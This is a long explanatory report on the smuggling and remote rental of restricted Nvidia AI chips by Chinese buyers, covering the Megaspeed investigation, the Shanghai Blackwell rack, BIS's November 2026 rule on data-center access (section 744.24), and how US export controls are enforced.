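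Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found other universities and research institutes buying or renting restricted Nvidia chips through Chinese suppliers. CNN found at least six blacklisted universities that had reported buying such chips in recent years, two of them in the previous few months, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). Blacklisting does not prevent a university from getting small numbers of chips once they are in China. The Chinese reseller has little to fear from US law, and the university can describe the purchase on its own website.

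These records are much less useful for finding large buyers. Private Chinese companies do not have to publish their tenders, so a technology company that bought smuggled servers by the hundred would probably not appear in the procurement records. C4ADS (2026) also searched Southeast Asian trade data and identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The servers that the Super Micro defendants allegedly diverted in a few weeks of 2025 were worth 38 times as much. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. It could count only chips that the documents named, and smugglers have good reason to mislabel them.

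## Megaspeed: a cloud company under investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under criminal investigation in the United States, is harder to judge than most of the buyers in these court cases, who had no real use for the chips they ordered. It rents out chips, so it has a good reason to own tens of thousands of them. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alice Huang founded the company in 2023 and that it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) counts it among the region's "neoclouds", young companies that offer Chinese clients remote access to advanced Nvidia chips.

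Until November 19, 2026, US rules generally allowed such a company to keep its chips in Malaysia and rent them to a customer in Beijing. Sending the same chips to Beijing without a license was illegal. Both businesses start with the same purchases and may use money from China, so investigators can't easily tell them apart from invoices and bank records and have to find out where the chips are.

### The missing 50,000 chips

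Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, while Nvidia had cataloged only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. At the implied average price of about $34,000 per chip, the other 50,000 would be worth about $1.7 billion, more than ten times the value of the goods in Operation Gatekeeper.

The lower number may be a count of sales rather than machines. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, describes it as the number that Nvidia told US officials its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed. In that case, Nvidia may not have known about some sales, because server builders and distributors often deal with the final customer. If Nvidia did count machines, 50,000 of them were not where it looked.

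Several explanations fit the gap:

- Nvidia did not visit, or did not know about, some of the places where Megaspeed kept its chips.
- The chips were in warehouses, waiting for space or electricity in a data center.
- Trade records counted some chips twice, for example when Megaspeed moved servers from one country to another.
- Megaspeed sold some chips to other companies in Southeast Asia, most of which could then buy them without a license.
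- Megaspeed, or someone who bought from it, sent chips to China.

In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips they held. Nvidia also told Washington that it had visited eight data center operators. Two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment on that.

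A cloud company might well store chips for a few months while a data center is under construction. Storing 50,000 of them would be expensive, since they would bring in no revenue and lose value as Nvidia released faster models.

Electricity provides a rough check on whether Megaspeed could run all the chips it imported. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so running 136,000 such chips would take more than 170 megawatts before cooling. Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, leased 18 megawatts from the data center operator DayOne, according to Malaysiakini. That is enough for about 14,000 chips, so Megaspeed would have needed nearly ten leases of that size to run everything it had imported. Landlords' contracts and power bills would show whether it had that much capacity.

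Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. It says verifiable evidence does not support the news reports about it, and it has hired outside lawyers to investigate. It has also announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The audit could settle much of the matter if it matched each serial number to a working machine and let outsiders check the result. Just counting boxes would settle very little, because some could contain replicas like the servers in the Super Micro case.

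### Imports after Nvidia's sales ban

Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025 and has kept the ban in place. But in November 2025 the company brought about $787 million worth of GB300s into Malaysia, at least 17,544 chips in all, according to the country's trade records, as Stanciuc reported from Bloomberg's findings. That is enough to fill about 240 racks of 72 chips each. Nvidia says the Commerce Department has allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacements since the ban, but repairs would not require that many of the newest chips.

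Server builders or resellers could have supplied the chips without a direct sale by Nvidia. The purchase itself was probably legal, provided Megaspeed had no Chinese parent company. But Nvidia's ban did not stop a customer under criminal investigation from getting Nvidia's best chips.

Nvidia's accounts of the ban are hard to reconcile. In the same month as the imports, it said it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told it did not. Around August 2026, its general counsel, Tim Teter, told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about Alice Huang, according to a person familiar with the call. In November 2026, Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner. Nvidia may have chosen to stop its own sales in 2025 while its partners kept selling, which would explain most of this.

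### Owners and customers

Megaspeed could have broken US rules without moving any chips to China. Under the headquarters test, if its ultimate parent company was in China, it needed a license for every H100 it bought after November 17, 2023, even for a data center in Malaysia.

Senator Tom Cotton raised this possibility in October 2025, when he asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate the company's ownership. His press release, which swark.today published as *Senator Cotton Requests Investigation into Megaspeed for Skirting U.S. Export Laws* (2025), called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company that he said the Chinese government owned. BIS later listed "7Road International" as another name for Megaspeed, which supports the connection but does not show who owns Megaspeed now. C4ADS examined corporate records and concluded only that its ultimate owners "may have ties"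 to China. Such ties would not be enough without a parent company headquartered there.

The reports that Megaspeed rents to Chinese clients are also weak evidence of smuggling. Such clients would give it a lawful reason to buy on this scale, because Chinese companies that can't import the best chips will pay to use them elsewhere. But they would also give it contacts who might want the physical chips. Under the remote access rule of November 2026, a business like Megaspeed's would struggle to expand even if it had never diverted any chips.

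### The investigations

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion detected suspicious activity, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. In June BIS agents and Singaporean officials carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The departments have not said what the agents found. The check took place five months before the large GB300 imports, so it could not have covered those chips.

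The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation, for reasons that are disputed. The New York Times reported that Commerce halted its own investigation and handed the case over after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators, saying that a senior Commerce official had agreed to it. Commerce officials replied that the senior official had neither told investigators to share information with Nvidia nor interfered (黃, 2026, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*). In the joint statement, issued eight days after the Times report, the departments described the handover as the next step after the site check.

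Stanciuc reported that Teter also called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, in late summer 2025 to ask whether the bureau had been involved in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. Megaspeed says Huang left the company on August 30, 2025, and has no position there now.

The two departments announced no charges in their statement of November 17, 2026, but promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". More than a year of investigation without charges does little to clear Megaspeed, because about two years passed before prosecutors charged the men behind the 750-server order.

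Malaysia and Singapore are investigating too. Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix re-exported any chips, and has stressed that it never cleared either Speedmatrix or its parent, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Customs records may not be enough, because they would show no export of AI chips if the servers left Malaysia labeled as ordinary computer parts.

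### The Entity List rule of November 23, 2026

BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List on November 23, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), BIS cited a significant risk that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced computing goods. BIS did not find that any of the seven had diverted chips. It gave no examples of diversion and did not explain how the companies were related or which transactions worried it.

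The addresses suggest that some of the listed companies are connected. 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026) compared the entries and found that Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International have the same three addresses in Malaysia. One is a unit in a shopping complex in Johor, and a third listed company, MSFusion, is listed at the next-numbered unit in the same complex. Companies in one group often have shared or neighboring offices, so the addresses are better evidence of who runs the companies than of where the chips went.

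The listing applies to everything that US export rules cover, including ordinary processors, network equipment and spare parts, and BIS will presume that license applications should be denied. Goods already on their way could still be delivered until December 23. This was BIS's first rule of 2026 to add anyone to the list. Megaspeed keeps the chips it has, but the listing makes them harder to repair. The listing also alarmed the company's landlords. The next day, DayOne began telling its lenders that it was ending Speedmatrix's lease.

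One of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown*. BIS did not name Apex's parent or describe any dealings between Apex and Megaspeed. Renting Megaspeed's chips in Southeast Asia would have been a use the rules had long allowed, while helping to move them to China would have been diversion. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use all legal means to defend its rights and reputation. As the subsidiary of a Chinese company, Apex already needed a license for advanced AI chips, so the listing mainly affects its purchases of other American goods.

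Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country did not want companies to use it as a "conduit" for getting around American export controls, and that talks with US authorities were continuing.

### The Blackwell rack in Shanghai

Four days after the listing, Bloomberg reported that restricted Nvidia chips had turned up at a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, the Yangtze River Delta Project. Its reporters found them in loan documents. Stan describes two borrowers:

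- Shanghai Shuoyao pledged a GB300 rack, which holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as security for a bank loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). The filing, from November 2026, included the rack's serial number.
- Shanghai Kezhan described a GB200 server, which also uses Blackwell chips, and 32 servers with H200s when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. The lender was a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency.

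This equipment can't have come from the licensed sales to China, because those sales excluded Blackwell chips and the first H200s arrived months after Kezhan's loan. If the filings are accurate, someone exported it illegally.

Bloomberg checked the GB300 rack listed as collateral by entering its serial number in a public warranty database, which showed that the rack came from Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server builder. On November 30 Gigabyte confirmed that the number matched a system it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Gigabyte said it did not know how the machine had reached China. It requires customers to promise in writing not to divert servers, and it tells them not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed companies. The rental restriction was stricter than US law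 at the time.

Gigabyte did not name the customer and would not say whether Megaspeed was a customer. Shipping records reviewed by Reuters show that Gigabyte's server unit, Giga Computing, had supplied Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. The date also fits, since Megaspeed imported its GB300s into Malaysia in November 2025. But other Malaysian companies were buying such systems, and whoever received this one could have resold it.

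Shuoyao says its ties with Megaspeed are "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". This confirms that the two companies have done business but doesn't show that Megaspeed supplied the rack. Megaspeed can also point out that Alice Huang had already left when Gigabyte shipped the rack.

The identified rack, GB200 server and 32 eight-chip H200 servers together contain a few hundred chips, less than 1% of the 50,000-chip gap in Nvidia's count. There may be much more equipment. Reuters found Chinese central bank records showing that companies linked to Alice Huang had pledged up to $270 million of AI computing equipment, much of it registered at the same site. At Megaspeed's average import price, that sum would buy about 8,000 Nvidia chips. But the equipment may include Chinese chips or older Nvidia chips that entered China legally, and prices inside China may be higher.

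### Jensen Huang's testimony

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. He acknowledged that recent reports had raised more questions about Megaspeed, and promised that Nvidia would keep investigating and cooperate with the government.

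His statement concerns what he believed, but a company can break some export rules if it knew enough to see that a customer was likely to be a smuggler, even if it did not believe so. By June 2025, Nvidia had reason to be suspicious, because investigators had asked for its records and it had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. He did not mention the list in his written statement. Nvidia's staff were still selling to Megaspeed before then, and what they knew at the time is not public.

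A case against Megaspeed would need proof that Megaspeed, not a later buyer, sent particular chips to China and knew it needed a license. Nobody has made such proof public. The Shanghai rack is the best lead, because Gigabyte knows which Malaysian company bought it. If that company was Speedmatrix, prosecutors could ask Megaspeed for the rack and any record of its sale. If it was an unrelated reseller, the rack would show that smugglers had brought Blackwell chips to Shanghai, but the evidence against Megaspeed would again depend mostly on the 50,000 chips that Nvidia had not counted. Gigabyte said that no US official had contacted it as of November 30.

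## Renting chips in other countries

Until November 19, 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips they couldn't import, using data centers in Malaysia, Japan or even the United States, usually without anyone breaking US law. Some reported rentals involve more chips than most of the smuggling cases.

### Why renting was lawful

US export rules cover the movement of goods, software and technology. When a cloud company in Malaysia buys an H100, the delivery is an export or a re-export, so the rules apply. An engineer in Beijing can later log in and use the chip while it stays in Malaysia, sending it data and instructions and getting back results.

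BIS took this view long before the AI chip controls existed. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion, its formal answer to a question about the rules, concluding that supplying computing capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS likewise did not treat letting a foreigner use a program on an American server as an export, as long as the person could not download it.

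After November 2023, a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary needed a license to buy a single H100, but under this reasoning it could rent thousands of them from another company in Singapore without one.

American companies and citizens still could not knowingly support work on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China, even if they supplied only a service. In May 2025, on the day it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS explained that an exporter might need a license to send chips to a foreign cloud company if it knew the company would use them to train AI models for Chinese customers for either of those purposes. A cloud company that already had the chips might need a license before taking on such work. These limits did not cover work such as training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer.

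Customers on the Entity List were a bigger risk for data centers. The list restricts goods, and a customer that rents a server by the hour receives none, but the legal risk is greater when a listed company occupies part of the building. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) warned that even operators outside the United States might face liability for sanctioned users in their facilities, including subtenants. BIS can also attach conditions to a license. It requires recipients of licensed H200s in China to screen out remote users who are on US prohibited lists or have ties to foreign militaries, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

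All these limits depended heavily on what the operator knew. A cloud company can see how much power and network capacity a customer uses, but it normally doesn't inspect the customer's data, so it may not be able to tell a model for aircraft design from one for missile design.

### Who rented, and how much

Most of the public evidence comes from news reports based on documents and unnamed sources. Reuters found in August 2024 that at least 11 Chinese organizations had sought restricted chips or AI models through American cloud services. Shenzhen University, for example, spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon account with access to A100s and H100s. The Information reported the same year that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle inside the United States.

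The Wall Street Journal described a larger operation in June 2025. In March, four engineers from a Chinese AI company had flown from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held spreadsheets, images and video for training a model. Sending so much data over the internet would have been slow and might have attracted attention. The company had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. The engineers trained the model there and planned to bring it home, which is easier because a model is much smaller than its training data. At 8 bits each, the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 70 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick.

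In November 2025, the same newspaper traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips to a data center in Jakarta. Nvidia had sold the chips to Aivres, an American server builder partly owned by China's Inspur. Aivres sold 32 racks of 72 chips each to the Indonesian telephone company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat already had a customer, the Shanghai company INF Tech, which wanted the chips for AI in finance and scientific research. INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with US export controls. Under the usual reading of the rules, each step was lawful, even though the people involved knew from the start that a Chinese company would use the chips.

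The largest Chinese technology companies rented much more. According to the Financial Times, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centers by late 2025, and such training had increased after the US government stopped H20 sales that April. DeepSeek was an exception, because it had built up a stock of Nvidia chips in China. The Financial Times also reported that Tencent was using most of the roughly 15,000 Blackwell chips that the Japanese company Datasection had obtained. In March 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud.

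Tencent's president, Martin Lau, confirmed the practice in general terms in November 2026. According to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026), he said the new US rule "sets everyone back in China" and left all companies with less advanced compute, regardless of when they had started leasing or building capacity abroad. He expected it to affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. Lau was speaking to investors, who would not have welcomed a delay, so he was less likely to be exaggerating the harm, as executives sometimes do when discussing regulation. His remarks are good evidence that Tencent was using foreign compute to train its main models, not just to serve customers abroad.

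According to Chan, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access could supply roughly a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. The institute made this estimate before BIS issued the rule.

### Renting compared with owning

A Chinese buyer that could get chips only on the gray market had good reason to rent. Northwestern Polytechnical University, the military-linked buyer that Reuters investigated, both bought and rented chips. Its January 2026 rentals, each of eight H200s, cost roughly $1.60 per chip per hour if the chips were available around the clock. The two H200s it bought in October cost about $65,000 each, enough to rent one for more than four and a half years at the January rate.

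For a buyer outside China that could get an H200 for $30,000, the chip would cost about as much as two years of constant rental. The buyer would also have to pay for servers, electricity and staff, but a large developer that keeps its chips busy for years may still save money by owning them. ByteDance could afford to own far more chips than it did, but under the headquarters test it needed a license to buy the best ones anywhere outside the United States.

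Before November 2026, renting was also legally safer than buying smuggled chips. A company could rent B200s in Malaysia under an ordinary contract with a supplier that had bought them openly. Buying smuggled chips meant relying on someone else's crime, and the chips came without a warranty or official repairs.

Chinese data law has made renting chips abroad less convenient because it restricts sending personal data out of the country. A company that wants to adapt a model to a Chinese bank's customer records, for example, will usually have to do so in China. This is hardly a problem for a developer training a general model on public text, and the finished model can then run on chips in China. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights might have interfered with this last step, but BIS never enforced it.

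Renting's main weakness is that the customer can lose access. The operator of a server in Johor can cut off a customer in minutes, and has strong reasons to if BIS threatens its supply of chips, whereas BIS can't switch off a server in Beijing. The operator's landlord may also act first, as DayOne did when it moved to end the lease of Megaspeed's Malaysian unit the day after BIS blacklisted the company.

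### Attempts to control renting

The Commerce Department first tried to find out who was renting. In January 2024 it proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal grew out of a 2021 executive order on foreign hackers' use of American servers. It would have produced useful information about customers like ByteDance but would not have stopped them from renting. It also left out foreign cloud companies that did not resell American services, including many of those buying chips to serve Chinese customers in Southeast Asia. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule.

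Congress considered a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would have amended the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could control remote access to a chip much as it controls the chip's export. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024, but the Senate did not take it up before that Congress ended. The House passed a new version in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate.

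BIS issued a rule on remote access without waiting for the Senate. In November 2026, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that the department was completing the rule. BIS released it on November 16, the week after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, and it took effect three days later.

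### How section 744.24 works

The bill would have let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) control remote access to chips. In the November rule, BIS instead used its existing powers over goods to control the supply of chips to data centers that rent to Chinese companies, under a new section of the regulations, 744.24. Part of the 2009 opinion on cloud computing still stands, but the rule "materially narrows" it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

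Under section 744.24, a seller needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center if both of these are true:

- The data center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power, in aggregate, to or for companies that have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another D:5 country.
- The seller has "knowledge" of this at the time of the transaction.

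Knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so Dell, for example, could not ignore signs that a cloud company in Osaka was buying servers for Tencent.

If a Singapore company rents 2,000 chips in Osaka and passes the access on to a company in Beijing, the Osaka data center still counts as providing computing power to a Chinese company. The data center's operator therefore has to know who its customers' customers are, just as chip sellers have to know who their distributors' customers are.

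Section 744.24 applies in every country to which chips are exported. It is separate from the license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, so American companies are still subject to it even though they are exempt from that requirement. It would cover a Microsoft data center in Johor, Malaysia, that rented 10,000 B200s to Alibaba.

An operator also needs a license if it starts providing more than the limit to Chinese companies after it gets the chips, even if it was not a party to the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster. Without this provision, an operator could buy chips to serve a local bank and rent them to ByteDance a month later. The section also applies to chips built into foreign-made products. The regulations normally exempt foreign goods with only a small share of controlled American content, but BIS does not allow that exemption here.

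BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so operators can't avoid the limit just by dividing a cluster between two buildings. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would count the sites together and whether to keep the computing power for Chinese customers separate.

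BIS will review applications case by case. On paper, this gives Chinese companies a better chance of renting chips than of owning them. If a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary applies to buy 10,000 B200s, BIS will refuse by default. That default doesn't apply if a Singapore cloud company applies to buy the same chips and rent them to the subsidiary, although BIS may still refuse.

Data centers that already provided more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a license to continue. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported that the period runs from November 19, so it ends on February 17, 2027. Operators must have the license by then, and a pending application is not enough. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which matters to any cloud company that will need Nvidia's next generation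 of chips.

### The exception for recommendation systems

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products online shops display and the videos social media companies show. It reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters a great deal to ByteDance, which needs large amounts of computing power to select videos for TikTok's users outside China. Without it, the company might have needed BIS's permission to keep running TikTok in countries such as Brazil.

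To qualify, a customer must use the computing power only for recommendations, and reporting requirements apply, according to EconoTimes. Training and running generative AI do not qualify, as the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost notes in *美国纳管AI算力远程获取，海外数据中心出租算力将须许可*.

The exception will be hard to police. The same chips can rank videos in the evening and train a language model overnight. Recommendation systems also increasingly use the same kind of neural network as language models, so the two workloads can look alike to an operator that sees only power and network use. The operator could ask to inspect the customer's software, but ByteDance would be reluctant to show anyone the code behind TikTok's feed.

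### What the limit stops and what it allows

To convert the limit into chips, divide it by the TPP of one chip:

H100: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

B200: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333

A data center can provide Chinese companies with 94 eight-chip H100 servers or four 72-chip Blackwell racks before it needs a license. TMTPost gives a similar figure of roughly 750 H100s or H200s.

The table compares the reported rentals with the limit, assuming eight H100s in each Malaysian server and 36,000 TPP for each Blackwell chip.

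| Customer | Reported chips | Total TPP | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 | About 1.3 billion | 108 times |
| Tencent, through Datasection | Up to 15,000 | Up to 540 million | Up to 45 times |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | About 2,300 | About 83 million | 7 times |
| Engineers' employer, Malaysia | About 2,400 | About 38 million | 3 times |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University, two contracts | 16 H200s | About 250,000 | 2% |

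All four commercial arrangements are well over the limit, while the military-linked university's is far below it. BIS justified the rule by citing the use of AI for weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, but a threshold on quantity mainly affects large commercial developers. Only the older rules on military uses and listed organizations could stop a weapons researcher who needs a few servers. The threshold makes more sense for slowing the training of the most capable models, which BIS also gave as an aim.

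A data center at the limit can still train a useful model. DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s to train V3, according to its technical report. The same work would take about five months on 758 H100s, compared with about two on DeepSeek's own cluster. A Chinese company could therefore still train a model like V3, which was among the best open models when it came out in December 2024, with rented chips and no license. But the strongest models now take far more computing. At 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have begun to control model weights.

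Running finished models, fine-tuning and small experiments are easier to fit under the limit. A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. This would work reasonably well for running a model, because each site can keep its own copy and serve its own users. It would work poorly for training one large model, because the sites would have to exchange results constantly, and networking them to do so might make them count as linked data centers.

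Data centers in the United States are a larger gap. The November rule concerns overseas data centers, and section 744.24 covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. A data center in Texas that gets its chips domestically makes none of these transactions, so the section does not seem to stop it from renting to ByteDance, as Oracle reportedly did. American operators are easier for the government to watch, and after November 2026 few are likely to want publicity for such a contract. Even so, it would be strange if the rules made it easier for a Chinese company to rent 10,000 B200s in the United States than in Japan.

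The companies that bought hardware to rent to Chinese customers may lose more than Nvidia does. TMTPost points out that a chip sale ends with delivery, while a rental contract brings in money for years. An operator that loses Tencent as a customer still has to repay its loans. With AI chips in short supply, it may find other customers, but a data center built around one customer's cluster may take time to adapt. TMTPost adds that the US government only has to make operators nervous enough to refuse Chinese customers, and doesn't need to seize any servers. The rule could then also reduce rentals that are well below 12,000,000 TPP, since refusing all Chinese customers is cheaper than checking how much each one uses.

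Beijing called the rule "economic coercion", and its Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures. According to Chan, Lau expects Chinese companies to rely on Chinese chips in the longer run. That shift would not help Tencent much with the models it had planned to train abroad in 2027.

### The dispute over earlier rentals

In the November rule, BIS also made claims about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". The legal status matters because violations of the export rules can bring heavy fines and, if willful, prison.

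The 2009 and 2014 opinions support the operators. Wiley reads them to mean that US controls did not bar data centers from offering remote access, even to places where shipping the same chips would have required a license. The House would also have had little reason to pass the Remote Access Security Act twice if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could already control such access. In its summary of the rule, BIS describes the restrictions on these data centers as "new".

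BIS has a better argument about chips that a cloud company bought for one Chinese customer. The 2009 opinion concerns the service of providing computing capacity and does not settle whether the earlier sale of the chips needed a license. BIS describes the existing headquarters test as covering chips "for entities headquartered in" China, and "for" could be read to include chips that an Indonesian company buys for a Shanghai company's exclusive use. A change of end user also counts as an in-country transfer, and a customer with sole use of 32 racks for years looks a lot like their end user.

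BIS's own statements and conduct weaken this reading. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the headquarters test, and it would not have needed to extend the test if the test already covered rentals. It also left the older interpretation in place for years while newspapers reported on the rentals. Even its May 2026 guidance on Chinese subsidiaries let data centers keep using the chips they had, as NTD reported. A court would probably be reluctant to punish an operator for an ordinary rental that BIS's published opinions seemed to allow. An operator that gave a Chinese company physical control of the servers, or hid the customer's identity from the seller, would have a much weaker defense.

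The 90-day deadline puts operators in an awkward position, because applying for a license means telling BIS which Chinese companies they serve and how much computing power those companies use. If BIS maintains that some earlier rentals were illegal, the application could become evidence against the operator.

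## How the controls are enforced

BIS leaves most of the checking to companies. Sellers screen their customers, and exporters declare what they are shipping. Customs officers can stop a shipment, US officials can visit the buyer afterwards, and prosecutors can charge anyone who lied. The later checks mainly deter violations, because the United States can rarely recover a chip that has reached China.

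### The budget

BIS has $235 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. Nvidia, whose revenue is now over $100 billion a quarter, takes in the equivalent of BIS's annual budget in about five hours. A single customer, Megaspeed, imported Nvidia chips worth nearly 20 times that budget. BIS also has to pay for other work, such as reviewing licenses and running the investigations behind some of President Trump's tariffs. In a 2026 opinion piece, CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, put federal spending on policing export controls at $122 million in 2025.

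GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. But BIS used the most recent increases mainly for controls on Russia and for a new office that protects American communications technology. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million from BIS, about a tenth of its budget that year, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

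The administration has since changed direction and asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal year 2027, which would pay for 290 more enforcement agents in the United States and 40 more export control officers abroad, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April that the new agents would bring in enough in fines to cover their cost, as Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reported.

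### Screening by sellers

Nvidia has a global team that evaluates customers and looks for warning signs. It also requires its cloud partners to share some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). A large cloud company could stay within that cap and still rent out far more computing power to Chinese customers than BIS now allows without a license.

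Server builders and distributors do their own screening, often of buyers Nvidia never deals with. People who screen customers may be holding up sales their colleagues want, as Super Micro's compliance team allegedly was. In October, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) relayed news reports that US officials had found gaps in Nvidia's screening too.

Sellers also can't search a customer's warehouse without its consent. Huang told senators that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look in all its boxes, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). If a customer refuses, the seller can only stop selling to it and tell the government.

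### What counts as knowledge

A seller that unknowingly supplies a smuggler has not necessarily broken the law. Many chip sales are lawful unless the seller has "knowledge" of what the buyer intends. BIS can fine a company for sending H100s to Beijing without a license even if the company made an honest mistake, but prosecutors seeking a prison sentence must prove that the defendant broke the rules willfully.

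Knowledge in this sense includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS can infer this awareness if sellers consciously disregarded facts they had or avoided learning more. In May 2025, BIS published a list of warning signs for AI chips, including a customer that can't show its data center has enough power and cooling to run them.

Suppose three distributors each sell 500 servers to a new company in Thailand that is secretly buying for someone in Shenzhen. The first asks for a lease and a power contract, receives convincing forgeries and ships the servers. It probably did not know about the diversion. The second notices that the money comes from Hong Kong and that the delivery address is a shopping mall, but ships anyway. BIS could argue that this distributor must have realized diversion was highly probable. The third tells its staff not to ask for the address because the answer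 might stop the sale. This is willful avoidance, and it can make the third distributor as liable as the second.

To apply this rule, investigators have to reconstruct what employees saw and thought, usually from emails and chat messages. This is difficult in a large company, where a salesperson may know about an odd payment and a compliance officer about an odd address.

Fifteen national security and AI policy experts asked Attorney General Todd Blanche on November 17, 2026, to examine whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers or middlemen after receiving evidence that they were smuggling, or had "deliberately blinded itself to export control violations" (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026). The signatories included a former CIA inspector general and Chris McGuire, who had worked on chip policy in the Biden administration. The Justice Department declined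 to say whether it was investigating. A person familiar with the matter told NBC News that Nvidia was not the target of any existing national security investigation.

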